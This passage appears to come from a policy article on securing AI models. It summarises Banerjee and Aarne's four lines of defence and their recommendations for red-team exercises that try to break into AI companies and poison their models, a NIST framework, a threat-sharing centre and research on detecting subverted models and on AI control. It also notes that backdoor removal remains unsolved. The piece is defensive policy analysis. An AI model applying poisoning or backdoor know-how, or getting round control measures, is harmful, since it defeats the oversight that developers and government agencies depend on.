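Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for much of this unprompted. Customers notice an outage at once, so suppliers have a strong reason to prevent one, but few customers can tell whether a model has integrity. They describe four lines of defence: securing the computers that developers train models on, auditing the data, inspecting the model, and "AI control", which assumes that a model might be compromised and blocks harmful behaviour. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and recommend four government actions.

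The first is a programme of red-team exercises in which intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms would try to poison the companies' models. The poisoning exercises would help to settle whether attacks that work on small models in a laboratory also work on the models that government agencies buy. They would be expensive if they meant training a leading model twice, and companies would want firm guarantees about who saw the results.

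In 2025 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a tool that operates a computer for its user. They found flaws that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI fixed them. This is evidence that government testers can find flaws a leading company has missed, though they were not looking for poisoned training. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also began a programme called SABER in 2025 to build a red team for battlefield AI, but it does not cover office tools.

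Will reported that in August 2026 White House officials said the government would review closed models for security risks but not open ones, although that could change. An agency that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines would therefore have to arrange its own review or go without one.

Their second recommendation is a voluntary NIST framework for protecting AI systems throughout their development. NIST's proposed controls cover part of this, particularly for organisations that use AI, but detecting a tampered training run inside a developer is a different problem.

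The third is an information-sharing centre for AI under the Department of Homeland Security, through which developers and security agencies could warn each other of attacks. The White House called for one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Such a centre could greatly help to detect slight, scattered errors that no single office can find, because 40 agencies that compared their audits would have 40 times as many cases as one agency. They would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake. Companies would also have to report embarrassing failures, and they may not do so without liability protections, which the government's ANCHOR framework lacks. CISA, the part of the department best placed to run the centre, has been shrinking.

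Last, Banerjee and Aarne want the government's advanced research agencies to recruit three programme managers, one each for detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and developing AI control. The Action Plan promised DARPA research on control and on how models work internally, which overlaps with two of the three areas. Judging by TrojAI, this research could be slow. After several years of work by some of the best-qualified teams in the field, TrojAI's final report still lists removing a known backdoor as an unsolved scientific problem.
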